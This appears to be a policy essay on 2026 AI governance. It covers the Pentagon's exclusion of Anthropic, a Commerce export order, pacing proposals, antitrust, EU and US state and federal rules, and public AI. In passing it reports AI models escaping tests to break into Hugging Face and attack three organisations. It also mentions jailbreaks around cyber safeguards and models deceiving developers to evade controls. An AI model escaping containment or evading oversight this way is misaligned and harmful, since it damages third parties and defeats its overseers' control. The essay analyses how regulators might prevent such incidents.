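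The Pentagon had a respectable case in the original disagreement. Voters elect the president but not Amodei, and a supplier that chooses which lawful operations to support has some control over the armed forces. Michael's worry grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Even so, the head of another company might use the same leverage to protect a foreign government he did business with.

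But this is a reason to buy from another company, as Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon already had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Stopping a boot maker from using Claude would not have made soldiers safer, but it would have warned other suppliers not to argue with the Pentagon.

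Anthropic got a hearing only after the decision, and Hegseth, who had made the designation, also reconsidered it. On June 3, he refused to change his mind. The D.C. Circuit considered this hearing enough because of the need to act quickly. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, civil liberties groups, and Catholic theologians.

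However, the judges were deciding whether Hegseth had the power to exclude Anthropic, not whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The second question matters most to everyone else, and a contract negotiation is a poor place to settle it. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" leaves it to existing law, which Amodei complained is out of date. If Congress banned such surveillance, no supplier would need to forbid it. If Congress debated it and allowed it, Anthropic could still decline the work, but it would have a weaker claim to be defending democracy.

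### The June order

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5, which it had released that week, and a related model, Mythos 5. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Americans living abroad could have kept their access.

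Anthropic cut off all its customers' access to its latest models to be sure of complying with a US government order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

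The government feared that hostile users could *jailbreak* the models, that is, trick them into ignoring their safeguards. According to Greenberg Traurig, the concern was a possible way around Fable's limits on some cybersecurity tasks, including finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had sent no detailed written support for its position. It also said other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

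Lutnick's department never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. The act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. They had never used one to stop all foreigners everywhere from using a product that had been free of export controls the day before.

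If that was the legal basis, Anthropic had little chance of a quick reversal in court. The act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. In practice, Anthropic had to persuade the department that issued the order.

It succeeded on June 30. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). "Alignment" could mean a repaired safeguard or a change in how the model treats foreign users. A government ministry in Brussels that used Fable would have good reason to want to know which one it was.

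People outside the United States had the least say. They lost access to the models without notice and couldn't read the reasons. The law used was made by a legislature they don't elect. Many could switch to another American model, but the Commerce Department could presumably restrict that one as well. Companies and agencies in Europe rely heavily on American suppliers, so a single letter from Washington could interrupt a lot of their work.

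The order was arguably a check on private power. Anthropic had decided on its own that Fable was safe enough to release, and if it was wrong, the victims of a cyberattack would have suffered the harm. A government can't hold months of hearings while a dangerous model is on sale. The government also restored access fairly soon, which it would have had no reason to do if it were trying to ruin Anthropic.

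Just Security reports that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The evidence for this is thin. In April, Amodei and White House officials had held talks about Mythos that the district court's order describes as productive, and some agencies had reportedly begun using it. But the secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dismiss. Earlier in June, Trump had issued an executive order praising his administration for "slashing" constraints on AI developers. Without published rules, Anthropic's competitors couldn't tell whether their own models might face the same treatment or how to avoid it.

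The government could have acted just as quickly with less secrecy. Lutnick could have published the order without the details of the jailbreak, explained what would end it, and said whether the same standard applied to OpenAI and Google. A law could also make emergency orders expire after, say, two weeks unless a judge who had seen the classified evidence extended them. Anthropic would still have lost its sales on June 12, but officials would have had to defend the decision to someone outside their department.

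### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* about three months after Lutnick's letter. He wanted companies to keep training models but take more time to make them safe. He thought the idea had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying those models, Amodei wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now he thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

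His plan starts with outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, who would work inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees and check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hindered this. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, if they could verify compliance.

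Altman and Musk welcomed the proposal, but the political scientist Dave Karpf did not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says. He objects that Amodei would let the industry design its own supervision, and would have the government require tests that Anthropic already performs, which gives it an advantage over its competitors. He also observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. (Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, did put off OpenAI's, saying that it would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions".)

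Karpf is most persuasive about the evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks let supervisors in because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by Anthropic could stay only as long as Anthropic wanted. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that might also hesitate to offend the company in the hope of working there. He expects a relationship like the one between Arthur Andersen and Enron, in which the accounting firm approved its client's misleading accounts while earning large fees from it.

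Public funding would solve some of this. If a regulator paid the evaluators and made companies admit them, Anthropic couldn't remove one for writing an unwelcome report. Evaluators might still leave for better-paid industry jobs, as bank supervisors sometimes do, but making them wait before joining a company they had inspected would help.

Trump preferred to leave supervision to the companies. On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it gives nobody the power to stop a company that breaks it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord includes internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*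 (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and would sell fewer chips if companies trained fewer models, said that trust and innovation were not in conflict. Basu notes that the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report undercut the industry's claim that it could police itself. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), so Amodei's hopes for global coordination had little official support.

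### When does restraint become a cartel?

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law even if they have good reasons. American antitrust law generally forbids companies to agree to limit what they sell. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to hold back their next models for three months, customers would wait longer for better models, and none of the three companies would have to fear losing business to the others. Airlines would face much less legal risk by agreeing on how to inspect engines than by agreeing to run fewer flights.

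On September 18 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treated the company heads' public support for an AI slowdown as an illegal agreement. They will probably need more evidence than that, because people can favour the same policy without having agreed to follow it, and companies are usually allowed to campaign together for a law even if it would reduce competition.

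Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, later asked antitrust experts about the issue. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

Guidance seems a better choice than a waiver. Regulators could say in advance that companies may share test methods and accident reports but may not agree on prices or release dates. A waiver would remove one of the few ways customers can challenge an agreement among the companies. It could also let officials pressure a company that criticised them by threatening to withdraw its waiver, a plausible worry after the Pentagon dispute.

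A law limiting the speed of AI development would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves AI, and a slower pace for frontier development overall. He rejected a complete pause because he thinks it would be impractical and would let authoritarian states get ahead.

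The speed limit is a waiting period between finishing a frontier model and using it to help build better ones. Amodei proposed that the law set this period at 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company's waiting period could grow over time. Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

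Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, considered the offer tiny. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would total 12 weeks, while a wait of 60 to 90 days for each would total 12 to 18 months.

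In his September essay, Amodei put the useful amount of extra time at a year or two. Over six generations, the proposed law would add time in the lower half of that range, while Anthropic's own delay would add far less than a year. More generations would increase both totals. Both probably overstate the time gained, because researchers could use older models or work on something else during each wait.

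The voluntary delay falls short of the proposed law because a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, while a law would make them wait too. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the short delay to hurt the company much. They might have reacted differently to a 90-day wait that OpenAI didn't have to match.

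Amodei thinks voluntary steps can spread through competition, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says the companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may work for publishing safety research, which helps with recruitment and is fairly cheap. It's less likely to work for long release delays, since the loss of customers might outweigh the gain in recruits.

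The plan is better than a cartel because Amodei published it, asked Congress to make it binding, and accepted some delay before anyone else had to. Karpf is still right about self-appointment, because Amodei chose which dangers to address, the remedies and the number of days, and Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait at any time. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate, but that doesn't give anyone a vote. The citizens' assembly that Landemore and Tang proposed would at least let people outside the industry help decide how long to wait.

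### Government control and democratic control

| | The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | The June order | The accord and Anthropic's delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Trump and Hegseth | Lutnick | Company heads, with Trump's backing for the accord |
| Legal basis | Two procurement laws | Probably export control law | None |
| Who can reverse it | Hegseth, the courts, or Congress by changing the law | The Commerce Department, Congress, or the courts on narrow grounds | The companies |
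| Who got a hearing | Anthropic afterwards, and outside groups in court | Anthropic, in private talks | Company heads and officials |

The officials in these cases had better democratic credentials than the company heads. Trump won an election, and he appointed Hegseth and Lutnick with the Senate's consent. But an election gives citizens control over a decision only if they can learn enough about it to judge it. A voter who wanted to punish or reward Lutnick for the June order would have had to guess what he knew, which law he used, and what Anthropic had changed to satisfy him.

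Citizens had more control in the Pentagon dispute, mainly because of the courts. Judges aren't elected either, but they made the government produce its evidence, which let the public see how little there was. The California ruling also protected other companies' freedom to criticise the government. By contrast, the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act would let a secretary exclude a supplier even if everyone accepts that its motives are good. CCIA, a technology industry group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading leaves contractors less certain of their position.

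A company's refusal can help protect democracy, much as a soldier's can. If a government could punish every supplier that refused to let its AI watch the whole population, it would face one less obstacle to mass surveillance. But Anthropic's refusal stopped very little, because the Pentagon had OpenAI's agreement within hours. As long as suppliers compete for the same contracts, the least scrupulous can largely determine what the government can buy.

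Congress could set those limits for every supplier at once. It could ban the military from certain kinds of AI surveillance, and it could narrow the 2018 act so that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion. Members would have to vote on both in public, and the next Congress could reverse either decision.

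## Steering AI by law

If Congress banned some kinds of military AI surveillance, someone would still have to check whether the military complied. Cities face the same problem with restaurant hygiene. An inspector needs a legal right to enter the kitchen, a way to learn how warm the fridge was last night, enough training to know which temperatures are dangerous, and a penalty that the owner fears more than the price of a new fridge.

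A regulator of AI companies needs authority to act, information about what the companies do, skilled staff, and penalties that deter. Strength in one rarely makes up for weakness in another. An agency with excellent engineers and the power to impose enormous fines can still miss a dangerous model if the developer doesn't have to report it. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, doubts that governments alone can regulate AI companies. She argues that law works only when those it governs can feel its effects, and that AI is spreading too fast for agencies to keep up.

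### Europe's rules and their first test

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers uses of AI from toys to police cameras and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2, 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

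For the first year, the AI Office could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Other parts of the Act have met more resistance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months and simplify paperwork for more companies. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said it would "let loose unsafe AI systems in the EU". Tran had already called the Act a diluted compromise, and blamed technology companies' lobbying, reluctant member states and American trade pressure. The Commission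 also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. The proposal left the main duties for frontier models in place.

Two accidents gave those duties their first serious test. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

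The Commission's authority is the weak point, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have contested the Act's reach on these grounds. Euronews raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

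An exemption for research makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but much less for those that break into somebody else's computers. If the companies' lawyers are right, the Act would apply only once a model went on sale, and an AI agent could do a lot of harm before then. The Commission could ask legislators to close that gap, but closing it would take years at the Act's usual pace.

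### What a 3% fine would cost

Suppose the Commission won and fined Anthropic the maximum in 2027, based on its turnover in 2026. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter. The growth rates that Fortune reported imply about $11.6 billion in the second and $4.7 billion in the first. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year would come to about $50 billion, and the largest possible fine would be:

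3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

The $1.5 billion is about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It is 5% of the $30 billion of computing that the company agreed to buy from Microsoft, and less than 0.2% of its roughly $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing. A company that can plan for commitments of that size can survive losing $1.5 billion. But the sum is more than two and a half times Anthropic's operating loss for the third quarter, so its shareholders would notice.

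Companies also discount a fine by their chance of avoiding it. If Anthropic saw a 25% chance that the Commission would discover a violation and impose the maximum fine, the expected cost would be $375 million, or two days' revenue. The power to take a model off the European market is probably the stronger threat, because the company would lose sales every day until it complied. However, European businesses that relied on the model would lose it too, so officials might hesitate to use that power.

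### Three state laws

US states have gone further than Congress in regulating AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three grew out of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed, when the first two were still bills, that legislators had shifted from making developers liable for harm toward requiring them to publish their safety plans.

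The heaviest duties in California and New York fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York requires them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a company discovered an incident on the first of the month, officials in Albany would hear of it by the fourth and those in Sacramento perhaps not until the sixteenth. (California shortens the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.)

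Illinois does the most to check whether companies are telling the truth. Its law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits don't start until 2028. Until then, state officials will depend heavily on what developers choose to report about themselves and on employees who come forward. California's law protects some of those employees from retaliation.

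A company also writes its own framework, and the state mainly checks that the company follows it. This can reward vagueness, since a promise to "take appropriate steps" is much easier to keep than a promise to stop training when a model reaches a particular test score.

The state laws also leave a gap in how they define an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with a federal draft and finds that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover models that deceive their developers to evade controls. An agent that broke into another company's computers might therefore go unreported if it hurt nobody and deceived nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly this kind of accident in 2026, and a regulator would want to hear about such accidents before one hurts somebody.

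The penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Such fines may still matter to a company that fears bad publicity or wants government contracts, but they couldn't deter one that expected to gain a lasting lead by breaking the law.

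### What Congress might let a regulator stop

The federal government already influences when companies release models, although no statute clearly defines how it may do so. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Altman called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had then given the "green light" for a broad launch, and regards this as the point when government approval became a practice. In an August letter published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), senators asked which laws the administration meant to use for such restrictions and which officials would make the decisions, questions that a good statute would answer in advance.

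*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills and finds that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of model evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and what the regulator could stop.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
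|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What the regulator could stop | The use or release of a model that fails government standards, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval | A dangerous model, but with no binding federal safety standards to judge it by |

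The SAFE AI Act would regulate companies' internal work the most, because its evaluators would test models before developers used them internally as well as before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and his colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research and development. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would give Hugging Face a much clearer claim against OpenAI.

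Running this would take many skilled people. Commenting on a different proposal for pre-release checks, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that such a check "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI could test two models at a time and companies finished five, it would have to delay the other three or let them through untested. The problem would be worse under the SAFE AI Act than under the other two bills, which leave most of the testing to outside organisations.

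The July version of FRONTIER shows how the outside approach might work. Licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was good enough, and separate auditors would certify that the company followed it. The Commerce Department would step in only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients. According to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill put a new Under Secretary for AI Security in charge and gave the office 180 days for each of its main sets of rules. It also counted loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, which would have closed the gap in the state laws.

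None of the three bills is likely to become law soon. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 2026 but none had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but bills that haven't passed by then expire and must be reintroduced. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

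Democrats also disagree among themselves, and in the weeks before the midterms they put forward a wide range of competing plans (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The most drastic, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass.

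Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, its rules might come late, because most of them would take effect 18 months after passage. The Commerce Secretary, however, would get emergency power to halt models almost immediately. If Trump signed the Act in July 2027, most of its rules would begin in January 2029, the month he leaves office.

### Asking a judge to stop development

Some opponents of the companies have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies'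 leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

Courts have a great advantage over most regulators in obtaining information. If the case gets past its early stages, the nonprofits' lawyers can demand internal emails and question executives under oath. Lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s made millions of pages of company documents public, and these influenced public policy long after the cases ended. A court order is also a more serious penalty than a fine, because a company can't simply pay and carry on as before.

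The authority is much less certain. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. That is hard to show for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A judge would also have no AI engineers on staff and would have to choose between experts paid by the two sides.

The companies can answer that their leaders issued warnings to get better safety rules, and that a ruling based on those warnings would discourage other executives from speaking up. All of them but Meta also face a contrasting accusation in the chatbot subscribers' lawsuit, that they agreed to slow down. A judge is unlikely to halt a whole industry under a general law against unfair business practices. If one did, a single trial court would have made a decision of worldwide importance, though higher courts or the legislature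 could reverse it.

### Have rules changed what companies do?

Government pressure has produced the clearest changes in how AI companies behave. OpenAI delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Both examples suggest companies will accept checks they once resisted. But they may be obeying because they fear the president, and another president could easily drop such requests.

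Law has had a less visible effect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in 2023, before any law required it, so those frameworks can't be credited to legislators. But the state laws make it harder for a company to drop its framework when a competitor gets ahead, and they bind developers that might never have published one. OpenAI and Anthropic have also replied to the EU's requests for information, though neither has admitted that the Act covers what happened.

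There is also good evidence that some rules changed little. The escapes of 2026 happened after California's law and Europe's duties had taken effect, which shows that a developer can have a published framework and still lose control of an agent. The rules may still be useful, since nobody knows how many accidents they prevented.

The best evidence about thin disclosure comes from an older, simpler law, New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an audit for racial and sex bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had investigators check 391 employers for these audits, and they found 18. The law lets employers decide whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring to count, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. The state comptroller later audited the city's enforcement.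 City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

The hiring law therefore failed for lack of both information and staff. Frontier AI laws are easier to enforce in one way, because regulators have only a handful of companies to watch. But those companies are much harder to understand than a hiring tool, and they can outbid the government for nearly anyone who understands them. The AI Office had about 125 employees in 2025, many of them lawyers and economists, while Anthropic alone now has thousands.

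Hashim and Irwin reported that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026. One of them believed it was "for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests, though that is only one side of a personnel dispute. If the employee is right, a regulator that relies on insiders to speak up has reason to worry, and California's protections would help only if the law covers the kind of complaints the employees made.

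Congress has sometimes moved quickly. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that FRONTIER went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. More than four months later, it had not become law.

### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise, which can occur without bribes. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies stand to gain or lose a great deal from each rule, so they pay people to study every draft, while the millions of people who would each benefit slightly from a stricter version have too little at stake to do the same. Agencies also rely on the industry's expertise, and their staff may hope to work there later.

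The certification of Boeing's 737 Max is a warning for AI regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane as safe. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control system that regulators hadn't fully understood pushed their noses down. The agency had the authority to ground the plane and plenty of penalties available, but it lacked information, partly because it had handed so much of the inspection to Boeing.

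Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, supports FRONTIER because he thinks a competitive market of independent verifiers can keep up with AI better than fixed rules written by legislators (Capitol Releases carries his statement). But if developers chose and paid their own verifiers, the market could reward leniency, as it did when banks shopped for good credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It would help if a regulator paid the verifiers, as with Amodei's evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could instead do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently, because there are only about five frontier labs.

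Vance's charge that heavy rules favour established companies has some merit. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. But a start-up with $20 million in revenue escapes the heaviest duties in California and New York. Large companies also don't all act as if they want rules that shield them from competitors. Major industry players opposed SB 53, Tran notes, although Anthropic endorsed it, and Leading the Future's donors have spent millions against candidates who favour stricter laws.

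A large company has more to gain from a weak law that satisfies public demand for action. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make dangerous releases even harder to prevent legally.

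Six weeks later, Amodei called publicly for embedded evaluators and limits on self-improvement, which go well beyond the draft as Hashim described it. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have offered Congress what it thought could pass. Either way, legislators should read the company's bills closely rather than rely on its reputation for caution. Schiff was "glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation", and he could ask each of them which clauses it wants removed.

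### Dividing the authority

Critics also commonly charge that regulators would concentrate power themselves. A Commerce Secretary who could block any model could favour companies that flattered the president, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how little such an official might have to explain. The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary emergency powers long before most of its other rules took effect. Its sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, press release, 2026).

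But officials are already holding back models by request and by private letter, so leaving the law as it is wouldn't deny the government this power. A statute could at least limit their discretion by requiring published reasons and a quick appeal. Whether the bills would do so in practice depends on details that their sponsors are still negotiating.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose spreading authority among several bodies that can check one another. They argue that existing laws treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and that each comparison misses something. They would treat some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and ask how power moves among the four. They define power as control over money, knowledge, public narratives, official decisions and physical force. Their proposal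 draws on the separation of powers and on federalism, in which national and local governments each have their own authority.

They insist that calling AI an actor describes what it does and doesn't make it a person. Even so, the label could help a company avoid blame. When software wrongly rejects a loan applicant, the applicant needs to know which bank to sue, but the bank would prefer to blame the AI. The case for dividing authority doesn't depend on the label, because a society that worried only about presidents and company heads would have the same reasons to keep any one office from deciding everything.

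One agency might write safety standards and another inspect the companies. A state auditor could expose an inspector who favored the companies. The Commerce Secretary could stop a model in an emergency but would need a judge's approval to keep it off the market, so a vindictive secretary could not ban it alone. The drawback of dividing authority this way is delay and confusion. If an agent escaped from a test in California and attacked a company in France, three or four authorities might each wait for another to act, so the law would need to name the one that must respond first.

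Some of this division already exists, though nobody designed it. An American president who wanted to protect a favoured company from scrutiny could tell the Commerce Department to leave it alone, but couldn't stop the auditors in Illinois or withdraw the questions Brussels sent in October.

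## Publicly funded computing and models

Auditors in Illinois and officials in Brussels may be able to find out what an AI company is doing, but they can't provide an alternative to its models. When the June order cut off Anthropic's two strongest models, a European ministry that relied on one of them could only wait or switch, probably to another American company. It couldn't have inspected how either company trained its model. Supporters of *public AI* want governments to pay for alternatives. The term covers publicly funded computing, data and models that serve public purposes and are accountable to the public.

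Markets also provide too little of some things that governments may want. A town that wants to offer books in Romansh, which only a few tens of thousands of people in Switzerland speak, needs a library, because a law can stop bookshops from cheating their customers but can't easily make them stock such books.

### What makes AI public

Taxpayers can fund an AI system without owning it. Even when a government owns the system, it may not use it for anything the public wants or be accountable for what the system does. Cominassi and Bani argue in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds* that public money is only the start of public AI, because a model that taxpayers paid for can still be closed to inspection and shaped by whoever built it.

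California's planned public computing service, CalCompute, has a public purpose but no funding or planning body yet. SB 53, the law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans, also provides for CalCompute to support research and innovation. The service would own and host a cloud platform, if possible at the University of California. But the provision takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. The 14-member consortium meant to plan the service can't form until then, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which has been campaigning for the money. The consortium's report is due on January 1, 2027.

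A private non-profit has taken the name CalCompute and asked for donations to pay for a framework report. It may do good work, but it has no public funding or publicly owned computers, and California's voters can't dismiss the people who run it.

### A Swiss model that anyone can inspect

Switzerland has a working public model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus in September 2025 together with the national supercomputing centre. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Developers of open-weight models often publish only the parameters, but the Apertus team also published its training code and information about the training data. About 40% of that data is in languages other than English, including Romansh, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

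Training it was cheap by the industry's standards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. The larger version learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

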